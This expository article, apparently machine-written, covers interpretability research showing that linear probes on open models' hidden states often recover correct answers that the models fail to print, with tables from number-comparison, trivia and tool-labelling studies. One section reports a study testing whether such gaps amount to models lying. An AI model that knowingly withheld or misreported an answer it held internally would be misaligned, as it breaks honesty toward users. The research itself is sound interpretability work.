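# Correct internal answers that language models fail to express in output tokens

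## How an internal state becomes an output token

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To choose each token, the model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, and anyone who runs an open model can record those numbers and check whether they contain the answer to a question. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained a simple classifier on the intermediate numbers of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to pick the larger of two numbers, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model's own printed answers were right 51% of the time, about what guessing would give.

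An answer can therefore be present inside a model, in some sense, but missing from its text. The sense in which it is present and the reason it is missing both depend on the steps between the prompt and the output token. There are few of these steps, and most are additions and multiplications.

### From the prompt to the last hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a stack of similar layers. A forward pass is one run through the stack, from the prompt to the choice of the next token.

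The model begins the pass by looking up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and the model has a vector for every token in it. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B to study counting errors. This open model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 36 layers. The hidden state at a given token position and layer is the vector the model holds at that position after that layer.

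A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result, so a running total moves up the stack at every position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. For layer ℓ it obeys

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention part and f(ℓ) the output of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out in their survey of the field, the last hidden state is then a plain sum: the vector from the lookup plus everything that every layer has added since.

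Attention moves information between positions. At each position it computes weights for that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from the vectors there, and adds the sum to the stream. This step is important in the number test because the model predicts its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt, and the two numbers are at earlier positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (often four times as long), applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Barez and colleagues say that models often transform features and retrieve facts in the MLPs.

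Information that a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading information and writing out its negative. So a fact that is in the stream at a middle layer may be gone by the last one.

### From the last hidden state to a token

After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the final position, which means that it rescales the vector to a standard size. Call the result h. A matrix then turns h into one score per vocabulary token. Much of the literature calls it the unembedding matrix; the plainer name is output head. It has one row for each token, and the row for token t, its output row w_t, has as many numbers as h. The score, or logit, of token t is the dot product of the two:

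logit_t = w_t · h

The model computes a token's logit by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in the token's row and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The decoding procedure then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the one with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again to produce the next one. The probability of an answer of several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

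An answer can be in h without affecting the output. Suppose, for example, that h has three entries and the vocabulary has three tokens, "first", "second" and "equal". The model is asked which of two numbers is larger, and earlier layers have written the correct answer into the third entry of h, as 3 if the first number is larger and −3 if the second is.

| Token | Output row | Logit when h = (2, 1, 3) | Logit when h = (2, 1, −3) |
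|---|---|---|---|
| "first" | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| "second" | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| "equal" | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Every row has a zero in the third place, so the verdict drops out of every logit. Softmax gives "second" a probability of 0.67 in both cases, against 0.24 for "first" and 0.09 for "equal", and greedy decoding prints "second" each time. On a test with equally many cases of both kinds this toy model scores 50%. A classifier that looks only at the sign of the third number scores 100%. One changed entry would repair the model: with the row (1, 0, 1), "first" has a logit of 5 when the first number is larger and −1 when it is not, and the printed answer is right both times. (Llama-2-7B makes errors that look much like the toy's, since Yuchi and colleagues report that it almost always answers with the second number. The same pattern could have other causes, though.)

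The example assumes that h is already normalised. If (2, 1, 3) is instead the vector before normalisation, and the model divides it by its root mean square, the verdict affects the output by making the vector longer. The divisor is about 2.16, compared with 1.29 for (2, 1, 0), so all three logits shrink by the same factor. The order of the tokens does not change, but the probability of "second" falls from 0.60 to 0.49. A verdict of −3 would lengthen the vector exactly as much as 3, so the drop in confidence does not indicate which number is larger.

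Real models have directions that behave like this. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the output head of GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, maps roughly a dozen directions almost to zero, and that a few neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively along them. Llama-2-7B has neurons of the same kind. These neurons change how confident the model is but rarely change which token it ranks first. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account by showing that, in models without the normalisation step, such neurons keep their characteristic weights but can hardly affect the logits.

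A model can fail to express an answer if the direction that encodes it is perpendicular, or nearly so, to the output rows of the few tokens that could express it. A direction perpendicular to all 151,936 rows is bound to be uncommon, but the failure doesn't require one. The usual measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia found a cosine of at most 0.032, in absolute value, between the direction that encodes a count and the output rows of the number tokens.

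### Reading the hidden state with a probe

The classifier in the number test is a linear probe, a model that predicts some fact from a hidden state by multiplying each number in the state by a weight and adding the results. Researchers collect hidden states for questions with known answers, fit the weights on some of these states, and test the probe on the rest.

For a yes-or-no fact, the probe is a classifier. It computes v · h + b, where v is the list of fitted weights and b is a fitted constant, and predicts "yes" when the result is above zero. Its accuracy is the share of test questions it gets right. Yuchi and colleagues fitted their probe on 8,000 number pairs, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and tested it on another 1,600.

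For a quantity, such as the size of a number or a count of objects, the probe is a regression, and v · h + b is itself the prediction. The usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than the average, and on new data it can fall below 0. A probe with a high R² can still be too imprecise to compare close values. In Mistral-7B, Yuchi and colleagues' regression probe recovered the logarithm of a number's size with an R² above 0.998. Yet across their models, the recovered sizes were too imprecise to determine which of two numbers was larger when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. Classifiers trained directly on the comparison generally did better.

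A third measure, AUC (the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms), depends on the order of the scores but not on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. For example, if two true statements score 5 and 4 and two false ones score 3 and 2, a cut-off at zero counts all four as true, and the accuracy is 50%. The AUC is still 1, and moving the cut-off to 3.5 would raise the accuracy to 100%. Comparing probes with printed answers can therefore easily mislead if one is measured by AUC and the other by accuracy.

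A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can find the information. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not by itself show that the model uses it.

### Reading it with the model's own output head

The output head is also a set of linear readers, one per token, and this makes a direct comparison possible. Take a question with two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The difference between their logits is the logit margin:

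margin = logit_yes − logit_no = (w_yes − w_no) · h

If decoding allows only those two tokens, the model answers "yes" when the margin is above zero and "no" when it is below. The margin is a function of h, and the answer is a function of the margin. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) conclude in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the best possible prediction of the truth from the margin is no better than the best from h, and the best from the printed answer is no better than the best from the margin.

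In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the margin between "yes" and "no" depends only on the component of h along w_yes − w_no. Changes to h along the 4,095 perpendicular directions do not affect which token scores higher, so information stored there can be missing from the answer. With nine candidate digits, there are eight independent differences between rows, which leaves more than 4,000 directions that do not affect the digits' ranking. A probe's weights v can be fitted to whichever direction best separates the right answers. The output rows are fixed after training, which shaped them on every kind of text in which those tokens occur. The probe's direction is therefore unlikely to always match the one set by the output rows, so it is unsurprising that a probe can be more accurate than the printed answer.

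This argument applies only to the last hidden state. At an earlier layer, information along a direction that does not directly affect the logits may still determine the answer, because a later layer can transfer it to a direction that does.

Researchers use the logit lens to see how far a model's prediction has developed at an earlier layer. They apply the output head, usually after the final normalisation, to that layer's hidden state and look at which tokens it favours. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, and found that in GPT-2 the favoured tokens tend to go from nonsense or shallow guesses in early layers to something near the final prediction, often well before the last layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens to find where a correct character count stops being the most favoured answer. It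 reads the residual stream twice in every layer, once before attention and once before the MLP.

A model can hold information that the lens does not show. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 was given a text that ended by repeating the phrase "when people say plasma". It correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed that word only in the very last layers. Before then, the model must have held something from which it could recover the word, in a form that the output head could not turn into the token. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) also showed, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, that the lens systematically favours some vocabulary items over others in middle layers.

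Their tuned lens corrects this with a fitted linear map for each layer, placed before the output head. The map is trained to reproduce the model's final output, which is a drawback when that output is wrong and researchers want to know whether an earlier layer had the right answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the hidden state would shift the scores of present and later tokens, averaged over a thousand prompts. Unlike these lenses, a probe is fitted to the correct answers, so its results have to be interpreted with the knowledge that it uses information the model's own output does not supply.

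### Three senses of having the answer

Statements that a model "knows" something it does not say run together at least three findings, each with its own test.

The answer may be decodable, meaning that a probe trained on other questions can predict it from a hidden state. It may be ranked, meaning that the logits place it above the alternatives. It may also be producible, meaning that the model outputs it in some context, perhaps when the prompt is reworded or includes worked examples, or in one of many samples.

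In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put decoding and ranking on a common scale. For each question, they pair every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one and compute the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If the only correct candidate outscores two of three incorrect ones, the fraction is two thirds. The measure is internal if the scores come from a probe on the hidden states and external if they come from the model's token probabilities. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge when the internal measure exceeds every external one by a sufficient margin.

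None of the three findings guarantees another. In the toy model above, the verdict is decodable but not ranked. A correct digit can rank above the eight other digits and still not appear, if a space or a line break has a higher logit. Gekhman and colleagues found that for 9% of their questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never output it in 1,000 samples. A model can also output a correct answer without representing it internally. A model that always names the second of two numbers is right half the time, and enough random samples will include many short correct answers by luck, so a correct output is evidence of an internal answer only if it occurs more often than chance predicts.

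In most of what follows, "direction" means a direction in the model's vector space, such as the one that a probe's weights or an output row define. But the word can also apply to facts. "Paris is the capital of France" relates a city to a country, and a question can go from the country to the city or from the city to the country. A model may answer one correctly but not the other. For this second meaning, we write "direction of a relation".

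A correct answer can be lost at several points on the route:

- The hidden state holds the answer along a direction in vector space that the output rows of the answer tokens do not read.
- The correct token leads at an intermediate layer, and the last layers push it down.
- The logit margin orders the cases well but lies on the wrong side of the threshold, or the prompt asks for an arbitrary label, such as "A" or "B", that the model attaches to the wrong verdict.
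- The answer requires a token that seldom or never wins, because it is rare, has an unfavourable output row or belongs to another language.
- The model can recall the fact in one direction of the relation and not in the other.

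## How far probe accuracy exceeds output accuracy

The probe-output gap is the amount by which a probe's accuracy exceeds the accuracy of the model's own answers to the same questions. The gap is 48 percentage points for Llama-2-7B on the number test, but much smaller on other tasks. When a probe chooses among the model's own answers to a trivia question, it is often only a few points more accurate than the model's normal output. The gap also depends on how the comparison is set up, since a probe usually learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples while the model is given a handful or none.

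### Comparing numbers in two notations

Yuchi and colleagues generated 11,200 pairs of numbers, two to nine digits long, and rewrote one number in each pair in scientific notation. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. On the mixed pairs, the models printed the right answer 50% to 70% of the time, while probes on their hidden states were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of the printed answers after further training on the task.

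| Model | Probe | Printed answers | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
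| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, output the right answer 94% of the time. Its hidden states are not public, so there is no probe result to compare with that figure.

The prompts for the two measurements differed slightly. The models had no training on the task, so they saw one worked example before each test question. The probes used hidden states from a prompt without an example.

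That worked example explains some of the errors. Mistral-7B, like Llama-2-7B, almost always named the second number. Yuchi and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating the example, so they swapped the two numbers in it. With either version, Llama-2-7B always chose the position that held the right answer in the example. (The researchers write that this was originally the second position, but the prompt they print has the answer first.) Mistral-7B and the distilled Llama model showed the same tendency more weakly, and OLMo-2 slightly preferred the second number with both versions. Llama-2-7B's score of 51% is a poor measure of how well it compares numbers, because the model copied a pattern from the prompt and the comparison in its hidden state had no visible effect on its answer.

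Every model improved when given more examples, up to five, with the right answer alternating between the two positions. The position bias disappeared in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2. But when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, the open models still did little better than chance, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75% to 85% of those pairs right.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, closed most of the gap. The models trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, the same kind and number of examples as the probes, and the average accuracy of their printed answers rose from 57% to 92%. The original probes averaged 96%, so the gap shrank from 39 points to about 5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct overtook its original probe. The fine-tuning adjusted only small matrices added to the attention parts of the layers and left the output head unchanged. The head's existing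 rows could therefore express the comparison quite well, provided that the earlier layers encoded it in a direction that those rows respond to.

Yuchi and colleagues also asked whether a better internal comparison causes better answers. They had found a correlation: models whose first three layers supported more accurate probes also printed more accurate answers. That could simply mean that good models are good at both. To test for a causal link, they changed the internal comparison by adding the probe's error to the quantity that fine-tuning minimises:

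total loss = language-modelling loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The language-modelling loss penalises wrong printed answers. The probe loss is applied nine tenths of the way up the stack and penalises hidden states from which a linear classifier cannot tell which number is larger, so reducing it changes that layer and the ones below. Adding the probe loss raised the average accuracy of the printed answers from 92% to 95%, removing 38% of the errors that ordinary fine-tuning had left. This improvement would not be expected if the internal comparison had no influence on the output.

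This is some evidence of causation, but it is uneven. Mistral-7B and the two Qwen-based models lost more than two thirds of their remaining errors, Llama-2-7B hardly changed, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became slightly worse. The researchers acknowledge that they trained on both objectives at once and did not alter hidden states while the model was answering. The result also doesn't explain why, before any fine-tuning, the models' printed answers were close to chance even though a probe could read the comparison with 96% accuracy.

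### Picking the right answer from samples

A linear probe can predict the result of comparing two numbers before the model answers, because the comparison has only two likely outcomes. Such a probe cannot produce an open-ended answer like the name of a town, so for these questions researchers have the model generate several answers and use a probe to judge which is right, usually from the hidden state at the answer's tokens.

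Much of the recent work on hidden answers goes back to *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024), which trained probes to separate right from wrong answers in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and their instruction-tuned versions. The signal was strongest at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On the TriviaQA dataset, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct reached an AUC of 0.85 at those tokens, compared with 0.75 for the best score computed from the model's output alone.

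They then sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probe score. Compared with greedy decoding, this raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 63% to 71% on TriviaQA and from 55% to 70% on arithmetic word problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained less, rising from 69% to 73% on TriviaQA and from 89% to 91% on the word problems. Part of the gain came from having 30 answers to choose from. Taking the most frequent answer, without a probe, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct 67% on TriviaQA and gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 91% on the word problems. For the base version of Mistral-7B, choosing by probe score gave 62% on TriviaQA, slightly below the 63% from greedy decoding.

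The probe helped most on questions that a model usually gets wrong and occasionally gets right. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked Blaenavon, which is correct. On all the TriviaQA questions of this type, the probe raised accuracy from 11% to 53%, while a random choice among the sampled answers would have given 15%.

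The probe clearly beats chance here, but the 42-point rise overstates the general gap. The researchers grouped these questions because the model kept repeating a wrong answer, so greedy decoding was bound to do badly on them. Selecting questions that the model usually answers correctly favors a majority vote instead, which scored 99% on them while the probe scored 89%, because the probe rejected some correct answers that the model gave most of the time.

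Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than a score based on the logits, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that the models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a type of task. A probe's success on trivia questions is therefore little reason to expect success on arithmetic.

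### Ranking every right answer above every wrong one

A probe trained on a model's ordinary answers may learn to recognise easy questions, because the right answers in its training data come mostly from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions. Recognising easy questions doesn't help the probe choose between two answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues, whose measure of hidden knowledge counts correctly ordered pairs of answers, tried to reduce this risk. They trained their probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model.

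The researchers' measure, K, is the share of correctly ordered pairs. They compare the probe's K with that of three external scores, which use only the model's token probabilities. The first is the probability of generating the answer, and the second is that probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, they show the model a candidate answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability that it answers yes.

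One real example is a ranking from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, for the question "Which company produces the Volvo B58?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
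| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking by generation probability puts "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. When the model judges the candidates one at a time, K rises to 5/8, with "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied at the top. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, but K measures only the order. The probe's scores were so low that a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected all six candidates, including the two correct ones.

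The study covered about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact (a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author) and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe's average K was significantly higher than that of the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and kind of fact. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, so if the best external score ordered half the pairs correctly, a probe with that advantage would order 70% correctly. The gap differed widely between models, averaging 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Asking the model to judge a candidate answer was the best external method throughout, and in Llama it came fairly close to the probe. Some of what a model fails to generate is therefore available through its ordinary output if someone supplies the answer and asks whether it is correct.

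Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 candidate answers to every question. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer by hand and found that the probe ranked it first on 9% of questions, although the model had never generated it. The figure is 7.2% when counting only the questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

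A probe can select only from the answers a model generates, which limits how much it can improve the output. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions, averaged over the three models. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised this by only 2.5 points, to 23.7%. When the correct answer was added to candidate sets that lacked it, the probe's choice was right on 32.0% of the questions. Most of the potential improvement was therefore on questions where the probe scored the correct answer highest but the model had not generated it.

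More recent work has found that some such facts become available when the model writes out intermediate steps. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models optimised for this kind of "thinking" recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The improvement did not come mainly from a wider variety of answers, which suggests that the extra text helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

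Other researchers have studied how much of the advantage requires hidden states. On a yes-or-no logic task, Villuri and colleagues found that the logit margin ranked the cases almost as well as a probe. The probe's lead in AUC fell from 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 in one with 8 billion.

### Tool use, grammar and lists of pairs

Studies from late 2026 have found gaps on different tasks, such as deciding what a user's request requires. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled requests by whether answering needs information from an outside source, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world, as booking a flight does. In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 more. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8%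 of the test requests. When prompted with definitions and four examples, the models printed all three labels correctly for only 54.4% to 69.5%.

Hidden knowledge explains only part of this difference. Choo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the words of the requests, with no access to a language model. It got all three labels right 83% of the time, also well ahead of the models' own answers. The labels follow conventions that are easier to learn from 1,600 examples than from four. For instance, a request to find a hotel counts as changing nothing, even if the user obviously intends to book one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the printed labels for whether a request changes anything were nearly as accurate as the probe's (98.0% against 99.2%). Most of the difference came from the label for outside information, where the printed labels were 78.8% accurate and the probe's were 97.3%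 accurate.

The probes used more than the wording of the requests. On 220 requests with misleading phrases, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the answer, they got all three labels right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 39% for the best text-only classifier. But the probes' accuracy was about a third lower than on the main test, so some of their success there probably came from surface cues.

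Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied a simpler case, in which the prompt itself supplies the answer. Their prompts list several entities with a task for each, add distracting words, and then ask for one entity's task. In gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a probe identified the right task in 73% of the trials that the model got wrong. Guessing among the listed tasks would be right 17% of the time for a prompt with six entities. The 73% is not comparable with the other probe scores because it covers only trials that the model got wrong.

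Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with saved copies from many stages of training. After 1,000 training steps, the model made 330 errors in 400 trials, and the probe was right on 75 of them. At the end of training, the model made 272 errors and the probe was right on 225. The model had improved, but the information a probe could recover had grown faster. The researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each stage, so the two figures don't come from the same place in the network. They warn against concluding that the model discards the answer when it converts its final hidden state into logits. In a separate test on the finished model's errors, a classifier that used only the logits of the candidate tasks did about as well as one that used the final hidden state.

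*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a probe can tell from the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural earlier in training than the model's output favours the matching verb form. This gap was already visible at step 512. Probes on random numbers stayed near chance, so fitting a classifier does not explain the result. The paper suggests that the hidden states separate singular from plural along a direction that is not yet aligned with the difference between the two verbs' output rows.

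A near-perfect probe may also detect something other than the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, probes distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUC above 0.98, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the insertion would make the final answer wrong.

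### The measurements side by side

The table lists the results that include both a probe accuracy and an output accuracy. In some rows the probe predicts the answer directly, and in others it selects from answers the model has generated.

| Task | Models | Probe score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of two numbers in different notations (Yuchi and colleagues) | Seven open models, 7B to 8B | 93.5–98.9% | 50.0–70.0% |
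| Trivia questions, best of 30 samples (Orgad and colleagues) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 63% |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73% | 69% |
| Arithmetic word problems, best of 30 samples (Orgad and colleagues) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70% | 55% |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91% | 89% |
| Facts about people and products, best of 1,000 samples (Gekhman and colleagues) | Three open models, 7B to 9B | 23.7%; 32.0% with the correct answer added | 21.2% |
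| What a request requires, all three labels (Choo and colleagues) | Four open models, 7B to 9B | 92.5–94.8% | 54.4–69.5% |
| Task paired with an entity, only trials the model got wrong (Ravulapalli and Chadha) | gpt-oss-20B | 73% | 0% by construction |

Excluding the last row, the two largest gaps occur where the probe learned an unfamiliar task from at least 1,600 labelled examples while the model had between one and four. Where the probe could only choose among the model's own answers, its accuracy was 2 to 15 points higher than the model's.

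Nearly all of these data come from open models of modest size. Probing requires access to hidden states, which companies do not give to outside researchers for most of their strongest models, and it can take a lot of computation even for open ones. Gekhman and colleagues kept to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because they had to sample, label and score 1,000 answers per question. The gap in the strongest current models has therefore not been measured publicly. But 94% of GPT-4.1's printed answers on the number test were correct, so even a perfect probe could beat its output by only 6 points on that task.

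## Whether a successful probe shows that the model has the answer

When probes first proved more accurate than printed answers, some researchers described the models as lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested how often that description fits. It compared linear probes with the answer probabilities of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets of questions with two possible answers. In a case resembling a lie, the model would assign high probability to the wrong answer while the probe assigned high probability to the right one. Only CREAK, a dataset of true and false factual claims, had a significant number of such cases. In the other two datasets, most disagreements arose where the model or the probe was uncertain.

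The probes also had the advantage of being trained on labelled questions. After fine-tuning on such questions, GPT2-XL beat its original probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 points on the third dataset. The probes also missed some of the information in the output. On science questions, GPT-J's probe was right 88.6% of the time, while a weighted average of the probe's probabilities and the model's own was right 90.5% of the time.

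A probe can succeed even if the model does not have the answer in any useful sense. The probe may work out the answer itself, or it may detect something that is only correlated with the answer. The model may not use the information that the probe reads. A probe that reliably detects errors may also not help correct them.

### Probes that work out the answer themselves

The hidden state at the end of the prompt "327+471=" contains information about both numbers. A powerful enough classifier could learn from labelled examples to add them, and it would then output 798 whether or not the model had done the sum.

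Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Their probes predicted grammatical categories from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random label and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always belong to category 7. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. A probe that scored 97% on the real task and 95% on the control would have a selectivity of 2 points, and its 97% would be very weak evidence of what the hidden states encode. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer them.

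*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this method. The paper points out that a control task labels "love" as always a noun or always a verb, although real sentences use it as both, and that the ideal probe would simply memorise the labels and guess for unfamiliar words. A probe that memorises badly may still be good at adding, so high selectivity does not rule out that the probe does arithmetic. Instead of selectivity, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, with a complicated probe adding to the total.

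Control labels work best when they match the shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. A probe that reads only the position would do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels, with an average lead in AUC of about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

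Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested directly whether probes do the addition themselves. They used 800 three-digit additions, chosen so that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B got half of them wrong. Their probes predicted the first digit of the true sum from the model's hidden state at the equals sign. In the last layers, three of the four types of probe were right more than 90% of the time. Since half of the model's answers were wrong, those three types must have found the true digit for more than about 80% of the sums it missed.

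The fourth type, a linear regression that outputs the digit as a number, failed at every layer. The model appears to arrange the ten digits around a circle, and a regression needs them to lie along a line. A probe that projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads off the angle did about as well as a small neural network. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, because the probe may not match how the model represents it.

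Sun and colleagues then trained probes on layer 5, early in the network, to recover the individual digits of the two numbers being added. These probes were 88% to 100% accurate. A probe that could do the addition should therefore have been able to predict the sum from layer 5 too, but probes predicted it accurately only from deeper layers. The researchers conclude that the model itself makes progress toward the sum, and that the probes refine "partial, noisy information" about the result. This seems right, but a probe might still do part of the addition, for instance by learning when to carry a one while the model adds the hundreds digits.

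An untrained copy of the model provides another control. Its weights are random, but its hidden states still depend on the prompt, so a probe can often recover what the prompt contains. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) fitted a probe for the day of the year to Pythia-1.4B and got an R² of 0.956 before training and 0.998 after. The control in *Learning to Read Out*, which fits probes to random numbers, is much easier to pass because random numbers contain no information about the prompt.

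### Probes that read something else

A probe can succeed using only a signal that correlates with the right answer. On a counting task, the length of the list may predict the count. A probe could also use plausibility, since true statements tend to sound more plausible than false ones, or completeness, since a complete sentence is more likely to be correct than a fragment.

Villuri and colleagues tested how well such visible cues predict whether an answer is correct. They had language models write conclusions from logical premises, then trained probes on the hidden states to predict whether each conclusion was correct. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. The table shows the AUC of both the probes and the classifier in transfer tests.

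| How the researchers labelled answers as correct | Ten features of the answer text | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with expected keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two AI judges, strict standard (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two AI judges, lenient standard (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so the mistakes were visible in the output. Combining the text features with the hidden states did not improve the predictions. Even before the model began to write, a classifier using four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe.

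Another problem was that the keyword method labeled 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, while the judges accepted only 5.5% by the strict standard. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and wording, so any hidden state that encodes these will seem to predict correctness. This false signal persisted in the transfer tests, which researchers often use to argue that a probe has found something general.

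If the answer text alone reveals as much as the probe finds, researchers cannot tell whether the hidden states also contain the answer. Villuri and colleagues avoid this problem by using a yes-or-no task, in which the printed answer is a single word. Plausibility is still a cue, since a probe had an AUC of 0.82 without the premises and 0.96 with them. Format cues are less of a problem in Gekhman and colleagues' study of factual questions, because the candidate answers are mostly short names and each comparison is between answers to the same question. But a probe could still learn to favour well-known names, for example.

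### Information that the model does not use

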